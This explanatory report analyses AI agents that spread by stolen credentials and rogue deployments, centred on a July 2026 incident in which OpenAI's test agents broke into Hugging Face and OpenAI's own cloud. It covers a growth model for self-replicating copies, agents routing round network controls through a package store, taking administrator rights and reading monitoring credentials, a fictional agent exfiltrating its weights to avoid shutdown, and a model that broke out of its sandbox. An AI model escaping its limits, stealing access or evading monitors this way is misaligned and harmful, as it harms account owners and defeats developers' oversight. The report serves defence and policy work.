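A large population of agents would find it hard to sustain itself on stolen access. Running 10,000 H100s would cost $600,000 to $960,000 a day, so the amount METR's thief used in three weeks would last a day at most. The theft from the team in Mexico ran to about $41,000 a day. Agents running on 10,000 H100s would need 15 to 23 such accounts at any one time and would have to replace each of them every two days.

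Even this is too generous, because most of the reported thefts supplied model output, and a copy that carries its own weights needs machines.

Purchased compute is harder to get than stolen compute, since an agent needs money and has to pass as a customer, but it then attracts less attention. A seller who is being paid has less reason to stop the use than the owner of a stolen account, who receives the bill. If the agent pays with stolen money, the victims will complain to their bank or the police, who would have to trace the payment before they could find the machine.

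Stolen access could also support the first copies until they earn enough to pay rent. If the average copy of Qwen3.6-27B earned more than its $24 to $48 a day in rent, after losses and fees, a population on rented machines could grow without further theft. If it earned less, the population would shrink as the money ran out. The replication tests have measured whether an agent can set up a copy, but they provide little evidence about whether that copy could earn its rent month after month.

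### How quickly would copies have to replace themselves?

Epidemiologists ask how many people each infected person infects. The same question applies to copies that live on stolen machines. The average number of successors, R, is

R = D × M × s

where D is the number of days a copy keeps its machine, M is the number of suitable new machines it finds per day, and s is its chance of setting up a working copy on each. If R is above 1, the population tends to grow. If it is below 1, the population dies out.

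Suppose a copy keeps its machine for ten days, the median time to detect an intruder in Air and colleagues' paper, and succeeds on one machine in three, as Qwen3.6-27B did against Palisade's first target. If it finds a suitable machine every five days, it gets two attempts, so R (the average number of new copies each copy makes) is about 0.67 and the population dies out. If it finds one every two days, it gets five attempts, so R is about 1.67 and the population can grow.

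Even in the second case, a single copy could easily lose its machine before it had a successor. If losses and new copies occur at random and at steady rates, the chance that its line dies out is 1/R, or 60%. With five independent copies at the start, the chance that all five lines die out falls to about 8%, so an early response is far more useful than a late one.

These inputs are guesses for the real world. One in three is too high for ordinary company networks because Palisade's targets were easy, and nobody has measured M. If suitable machines are as hard to find as Air and colleagues suspect, a low M would stop growth however well the model copies itself.

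*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that copies will improve as they spread, because those better at evading detection, making money or resisting interference will replace the others. This can happen only if copies differ in ways they can pass on. Exact copies have the same weights, so only their notes, instructions and harnesses can vary unless the agents also train new models. Zhou and Freeman found that later copies did better with advice from earlier ones, so notes can matter. But many biological lineages vary and still go extinct, and a few bad weeks could end a small population before selection had much effect.

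### Could defenders shut the copies down?

Revoking the stolen credentials is the most obvious way to stop copies that depend on them, and Hugging Face did this in July to cut off the agents' access. Revocation works less well against copies on unrelated accounts, because revoking one credential may remove only one copy and each owner has to discover the theft separately. It also fails if the copies have created their own accounts or hold a signing key.

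A small team would almost certainly notice the $720 to $1,440 that one copy of Qwen3.6-27B would add to its monthly cloud bill. For a company that spends $1 million a month on cloud services, the same copy would add about 0.1%. But a population of copies that takes so little from each account needs many accounts, and each additional account makes it more likely that somebody notices. Some owners would also notice a GPU machine in an account that had never used one, whatever it cost.

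The size of the weights limits which models could spread. Smaller open-weight models are the easiest to move and host, but they tend to be worse at breaking into systems and earning money. A model as slow as the one on Anthropic's TV boxes could do very little to support itself. Size will be less of a limit as small models improve, though a copy will still need a machine fast enough to make it useful.

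Cooperation among cloud providers could make a big difference, since they own much of the hardware that can run a capable model quickly. They could warn one another about abused accounts and payment details, so that a copy expelled from one provider could not simply move to the next. However, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that no party could enforce a shutdown across all the systems involved. The measures it offers a deploying organisation, such as limits on total spending and on the number of copies, apply before the agents escape.

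Air and colleagues similarly warn, correctly, that a population spread over many machines would have no single off switch. Defenders don't need one if they can remove copies faster than the copies replace themselves, and a hundred companies that each clean their own systems can do this without a common authority. *The AI Risk Spectrum* goes too far when it describes shutting down servers as ineffective once an AI system can replicate reliably, because each shutdown still takes a server away from the copies. However, a slow or patchy response might well leave R above 1.

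### Rogue deployments on a developer's own machines

An agent that works inside an AI company may be able to create a rogue deployment on the company's own computers, without stealing weights, earning money or finding a vulnerable machine. Those computers already have the weights, the harness and the GPUs, and the agent may have a login that lets it start jobs on them. For the largest closed models, this is much more realistic than running copies outside the company.

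A rogue deployment is vulnerable because one company owns every machine involved and can turn them all off. Its danger therefore depends on how well it could stay hidden and whether it could survive once somebody looked for it.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, assessed this danger at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw reasoning, along with non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR sorted the evidence into means (which harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards). It concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust.

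METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that the agents could not have hidden a sizeable deployment from an active investigation, or built one that would withstand a high-priority effort to shut it down. Both limits depend on somebody suspecting a problem, so a small deployment that nobody was looking for might have lasted longer.

An agent might start a rogue deployment just to finish a task. Robert Wiblin, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that limits on compute were the main reason a model might do so in mid-2026. Developers usually give a model a fixed budget for a task, and extra resources make it more likely to finish before the budget runs out. The agent that replaced an exhausted GPT-3.5 account with a free service did so for a similar reason. A rogue deployment started for this reason might end with the task, but an agent that had learned to get more compute this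 way could do it again on the next task.

METR's assessment of opportunity drew partly on an exercise in which a tester worked inside Anthropic for three weeks. According to 80,000 Hours, he had to imagine that he was a malicious Claude and work out how to launch a rogue deployment without getting caught. An exercise like this is a good way to find gaps in monitoring, but it is weaker evidence that an agent would find them, because a human expert with three weeks to plan may be better at this than the agents of that time were.

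The companies also had some control over what the public learned. Each could withdraw without the public knowing before it approved the use of its non-public information. They could also redact or anonymise that information. METR admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. But the companies had no right to approve the final report, and METR stands by its conclusions. If these arrangements biased the result, they probably made the companies look slightly safer than they were.

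METR's assessment covered 16 February to 16 March, before the July break-in to OpenAI's own cloud. OpenAI's responders removed the agents' accounts and containers after that break-in. Their success is consistent with METR's view that a determined response would work, but it was an easy test because the agents were not trying to keep hidden copies running. METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially within months, and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

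An agent in a rogue deployment could also steal the weights itself. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting a loss of control from public information, describes a fictional agent that expects its developer to modify it or shut it down. Over several weeks, the agent obtains extra compute through requests that look legitimate and uses stolen API credentials to copy its weights to outside cloud machines. Researchers notice the odd use of resources and try to isolate the agent, but several outside copies are already running. Getting a closed model's weights out is probably the hardest step in this scenario. Still, the scenario shows why a developer that finds a small rogue deployment can't assume that shutting it down will stop every copy.

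### Replication in developers' safety policies

Anthropic and OpenAI once treated autonomous replication as a capability that would call for stronger safeguards, but neither company's main framework does so now.

Anthropic's policy dates from September 2023. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company replaced its threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation with a "checkpoint" in October 2024, a month before METR published its threat model. Reaching the threshold would have automatically triggered higher safety standards, whereas the checkpoint led only to more testing and faster preparation of stronger safeguards.

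Anthropic says it adopted the original threshold partly to have one in place while it learned more about the threats. It came to believe that replication ability, at the levels it had first considered, did not require its next set of safeguards, ASL-3. This judgement is about how much harm those abilities could do, so the sharp rise in test scores since then does not refute it. But it covered only those levels, and an agent that can break into a machine and install itself there is more capable than the agents of 2024.

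Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, has no threshold for replication. Two of its four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one concerns the automation of research.

The threshold for misaligned systems covers part of the same danger. It applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects it to apply first to systems used within major AI companies, so a rogue deployment there could fall under it. A few copies of a stolen model on strangers' cloud accounts would fit the description poorly, because nobody would be relying on them.

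Dropping the trigger also changed less in practice than one might expect. Anthropic already maintains ASL-3 protections, including measures against the theft of weights, because of its weapons threshold. It also plans to log all critical AI development work and search the logs for concerning behaviour by insiders, including its own AI systems. Those searches would help against rogue deployments whether or not the policy mentions replication. The policy separates these plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

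OpenAI changed its approach in April 2025, when it made autonomous replication and adaptation a Research Category in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. This label covers abilities that could cause severe harm but do not yet meet OpenAI's criteria for a Tracked Category. OpenAI said it was still developing threat models and better tests for these areas. The three Tracked Categories in its *Preparedness Framework* are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

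One of these, cybersecurity, covers much of what a replicating agent would need. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, classifies the company's Astra model as Critical for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A model with that ability gets stronger safeguards even though OpenAI does not track replication separately. This leaves a gap for agents that spread using stolen logins and ordinary system administration, which requires much less skill.

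The July incident may yet change OpenAI's framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that a rewrite was under way, but two weeks later OpenAI still judged Astra under the existing version. A separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, already lists loss of control as a risk. Its definition includes a model evading its developer's controls, and autonomous conduct that would count as theft if a human did it. This could cover an agent that steals credentials to pay for its own compute. However, the definition describes a type of risk and does not set a capability threshold for adding safeguards.

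These policies bind only the companies that adopt them. All of Palisade's copies were open-weight models, so a population of such copies could grow even if no model at Anthropic or OpenAI crossed a threshold.

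## Which safeguards limit what an agent can do with a credential?

A narrow scope restricts what a credential can access, a spending limit restricts how much compute it can buy, and network isolation restricts where an agent can use it. OpenAI had some safeguards in place in July 2026, and its monitoring raised an alert two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, but it had no rule requiring someone to stop a suspicious run.

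### Limits on access

Narrowing a credential's scope, meaning the actions it permits, is the most direct way to limit access. Cursor's agent would have done far less damage with the token it found at PocketOS if Railway had accepted the token only for managing web domains. But scope doesn't limit how much a credential is used. The researcher who lost METR's key had no access to unreleased models, so the thief couldn't use those either, but the thief still ran up about $600,000 of use on public models. Scope also doesn't stop an agent from misusing a permission it was given. OpenAI's agents built their first message board with the same login they used for installing software.

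A short lifetime limits how long a stolen credential works, which helps most when the thief uses it slowly or nobody notices the theft. It helps less against agents that work fast and share what they find, as OpenAI's did. Scope can matter more than lifetime. On 9 July, according to OpenAI, its package store issued agents tokens that were valid for a year but carried only the rights of an anonymous user. The agents then tried and failed to get administrator rights, and had to find a different flaw four days later.

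Giving each agent its own identity lets the operator see which agent did what and cut off that agent alone, though it doesn't prevent misuse. With separate logins, OpenAI could have shut out the agents that took over its package store in June without interrupting the others. This works only if the service requires a login for everything, which the rebuilt store did not. It also fails if agents lend each other their credentials. Tying each credential to one machine or program can prevent lending, but Booth and colleagues ask how anyone would enforce this for agents.

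### Keeping secrets and networks out of reach

A harness can keep a key outside the sandbox and add it to the agent's requests after they leave. The agent can then use the account but can't copy the key, post it on a message board or reveal it to a stranger. METR's attacker got the key by asking an agent for it, so this setup would have made the theft harder. It would not have stopped the attacker from giving the agent work at METR's expense while the dashboard was open.

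A developer can secure only its own credentials. The 14 Hugging Face credentials were in a public dataset, and OpenAI couldn't remove them. Network isolation is the better safeguard here, because an agent can't use a Hugging Face token if it can't reach Hugging Face.

Isolation is only as good as the most exposed system the agent can still reach. On 9 July, OpenAI's outbound controls blocked an agent from getting online, and the agent went through the package store instead. In May, other agents had used exposed tokens through a browsing channel that OpenAI had approved. A read-only channel would have stopped them from creating a repository on Hugging Face, but they could still have used the tokens to read private files.

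SANS Internet Storm Center draws the same lesson from an earlier case, in which the security company Check Point showed that data could still leave a ChatGPT sandbox that blocked ordinary web traffic. OpenAI closed the route Check Point used in February 2026, and nobody has found evidence of real abuse.

### Limits on compute

Spending limits and quotas cap how many agents one account can run. A limit of $1,000 a day on METR's key would have held the three-week theft to $21,000, or 3.5% of the actual figure. METR's own evaluations might also have hit that limit, since they use a lot of compute. A spending limit does almost nothing to restrict access, because a single cheap request can download a private file.

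Identity checks on new cloud customers would not have stopped the thief in the METR case either. The provider checks who is opening an account, and METR had given its real identity. Someone who steals a customer's key uses an account that has already passed the check, so their requests appear to come from a known customer with a good record. Some AI models are available only to customers who have passed extra checks, and a key stolen from one of those customers would give the thief access to those models too. Identity checks do make it harder for an agent to open its own account and rent machines with money it has earned or stolen.

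Providers could make identity checks more effective by repeating them when an account's behaviour changes. If a company that has never rented a GPU suddenly asks for fifty, the provider could require confirmation through a person it already knows. An agent with a stolen login would probably find that harder than filling in a form. But the check would miss a thief who stayed within the customer's usual pattern, which in METR's case included very heavy use.

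METR has since begun monitoring for unusual use of its keys. It has also shortened the lifetime of its credentials and narrowed various permissions.

### Revoking a credential or reviewing an action

Revocation stops future use of a credential, but it doesn't recover stolen data or close accounts the agent has created. The defender also has to know which credentials the agent has taken. If the agent has inherited a signing key, revoking individual tokens achieves little.

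Reviewing an action before it runs can prevent damage. The harness holds the action until a person or a second model approves it. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has an "auto-review" mode in which another model examines actions that need elevated permissions and either blocks risky ones or asks the user. OpenAI ran this reviewer over records of the July incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested.

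A reviewer that catches most dangerous actions could be enough, because an intrusion takes many steps and the reviewer needs to catch only one. If it missed one dangerous action in ten, and the misses were independent, a chain of five would get through once in 100,000 attempts. In practice the misses would not be independent, because an automated reviewer that once accepts an agent's claim that everything is simulated will probably accept it again at the next step. A human reviewer who has to approve hundreds of harmless requests a day may stop reading them.

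### What would have helped in July 2026?

OpenAI's first chance to act came in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. A clear duty to escalate would have mattered most then. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or understand its significance.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network for services they could connect to. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the package store both to exchange messages and to get into the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run, and nothing required anyone to act on the detection. Agents had taken administrator rights over the store only the day before, so pausing the run and checking the store's list of accounts might have ended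 the episode at that point.

The next alert came on 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the store. This time responders found the unauthorised account, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator rights. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and shortly after midnight the agents were online again by another route. Revocation had removed the old credentials, but the rebuilt store was still connected to the internet. Network isolation, or a delay until somebody had tested the rebuilt store against the same agents, would have helped most.

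OpenAI had monitors that could read its models' written reasoning, but for the next several days it was not running them on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A person would still have had to stop the run, as the alert of 27 June shows.

Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data, and did not yet suspect its own agents.

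At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity by accounts linked to the package store. At 14:43, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud storage, including credentials for the monitoring tool. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. A rule to pause within 30 minutes of the alert would have stopped the agents about two hours before they read the secrets. Even without a pause, narrower permissions on service accounts would have limited what the agents could read.

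OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion on 20 July. It had found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with Organization 1, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two during its own response. Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered it was responsible by trying to help.

Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's package store during its investigation. If the companies had compared such details on 17 July, OpenAI might have made the connection then. This would have been too late to protect Hugging Face, but OpenAI could have stopped its tests two days before agents entered its own cloud.

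### What OpenAI and Anthropic have changed

OpenAI has removed the package store from the affected research environment. High-risk tests now run in separate virtual machines, and OpenAI says technical controls block even indirect internet access. OpenAI also requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or testing.

OpenAI's most severe alerts now page staff at any hour. Staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, whereas in June they needed a reason to stop the run. OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers.

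Anthropic's July incidents happened in a test environment that another organisation had built. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It has added a classifier that monitors for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

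Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to keep API keys out of the test environment, cut off the internet by default and check both before each test. Prompts should tell the model which targets and networks are out of bounds, and should forbid it to use the internet rather than claim that it has no connection. In July, that claim was false and may have led Claude to doubt that the systems it saw were real. Internally, Anthropic has reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to model weights or customer data, and its computing clusters block outgoing traffic by default.

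OpenAI and Anthropic are also trying to change how their models behave. OpenAI is rewarding models for recognising a broken task and stopping, and training them to stay within their permissions even when they find exposed credentials. To test how much broken training tasks matter, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's released models behaved less badly. This supports the view that training rewards cause much of the problem, which makes repairing training tasks a safeguard too.

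### Do a product's instructions and harness make an agent safer?

OpenAI's most striking evidence for its safeguards is a follow-up test in which its product harness and instructions cut attacks on out-of-scope infrastructure by a factor of over 100, compared with the generic instructions it uses for research models. OpenAI reports this figure for ChatGPT in its August summary and a similar fall for Codex, to less than 1% of the baseline, in its technical report.

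This is a preliminary result from the developer's own test. OpenAI says the rate "can" fall this far, so the reduction may be smaller in other conditions, and it gives the ratio without the underlying rates. The result also describes only what models tend to do, and an agent that ignores its instructions has the same abilities as before.

A hundredfold reduction could still leave a serious problem at OpenAI's scale. About 700 agents joined the attack in July. Reducing that number by the same factor would have left about seven, and a single agent took the two steps that opened up Hugging Face. But seven agents would have had far fewer others to recruit and learn from, so the attack might never have grown.

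### Standards for agent identity

NIST's project on agent identity would mostly adapt existing standards. One is OAuth, which lets a user grant a program limited access to an account without sharing a password. Another is SPIFFE, which gives each running program its own cryptographic identity. A third, SCIM, could let an organisation create and remove an agent's accounts across many systems at once.

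Open questions raised by Booth and colleagues include how an agent can prove that it is acting for a particular person, how to keep logs that the agent cannot tamper with, and how to judge the sensitivity of information that an agent has combined from several sources. The project is meant to produce a practice guide with a working example. In November, nine months after the concept paper, Galluzzo still described it as planned.

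The first version of the standards will cover agents that organisations run on their own systems, but not agents from untrusted outside sources, which OpenAI's agents were to Hugging Face. The standards could therefore help a company like OpenAI control its agents and a company like Hugging Face limit its own service accounts. They will not help a website decide whether to trust an unknown agent that presents a valid token.

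### Did the law require anyone to report the incidents?

California's main law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. The triggers listed in Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) involve death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. A California State Assembly analysis puts the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

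The Hugging Face intrusion was well short of that. State officials said it did not meet the reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. LawAI, a legal research institute, takes a similar view of state reporting laws generally, and adds that even a mandatory report would contain very little information. The public knows the details of the incident because the companies chose to publish them.

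In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models that are still in training or testing. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the company had once opposed the law. OpenAI's proposal would cover conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That would clearly include the Hugging Face intrusion, but not an agent that picked up a colleague's token inside its own company. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, say that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. This matters beyond the state because New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

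The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents without undue delay, but it doesn't settle how serious an incident has to be. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable and that future ones may not be. But in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) doubts that the act required the report that OpenAI filed. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quotes the European Commission as saying that OpenAI filed no formal report on the "RubyGems" incident. Hennis and Euractiv can both be right if they are describing different incidents.

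The EU's AI Office, which has had enforcement powers since August, has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about the summer's incidents. It found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). A regulator's demand for information can uncover more than a short incident report, but the regulator first has to know that something happened. If neither the victim nor the developer notices that an agent has misused a credential, no regulator will learn of it under any of these laws.

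### What the safeguards cost

Tighter limits make agents less useful. An agent without internet access can't look up documentation, and one that has to wait for approval can't work through the night. OpenAI connected its package store to the internet because agents needed software to do their tasks.

The developers have also delayed some training and product work. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold. Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month in the spring and flagged problems in over 10% of them. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features.

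Some safeguards hinder defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safety filters rejected the records because they contained real attack commands. Its staff switched to running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines, as SANS Internet Storm Center recounts.

Restrictions can encourage the behaviour they are meant to prevent. OpenAI's agents probed more when an expected tool or connection was missing. A developer that removes an agent's access without changing its task may make the task unsolvable. Anthropic therefore asks evaluators to confirm that each task is solvable before they start, and OpenAI wants its models to ask for help or stop when it isn't. An agent that can report a missing permission and get credit for it has less reason to look for someone else's credential.
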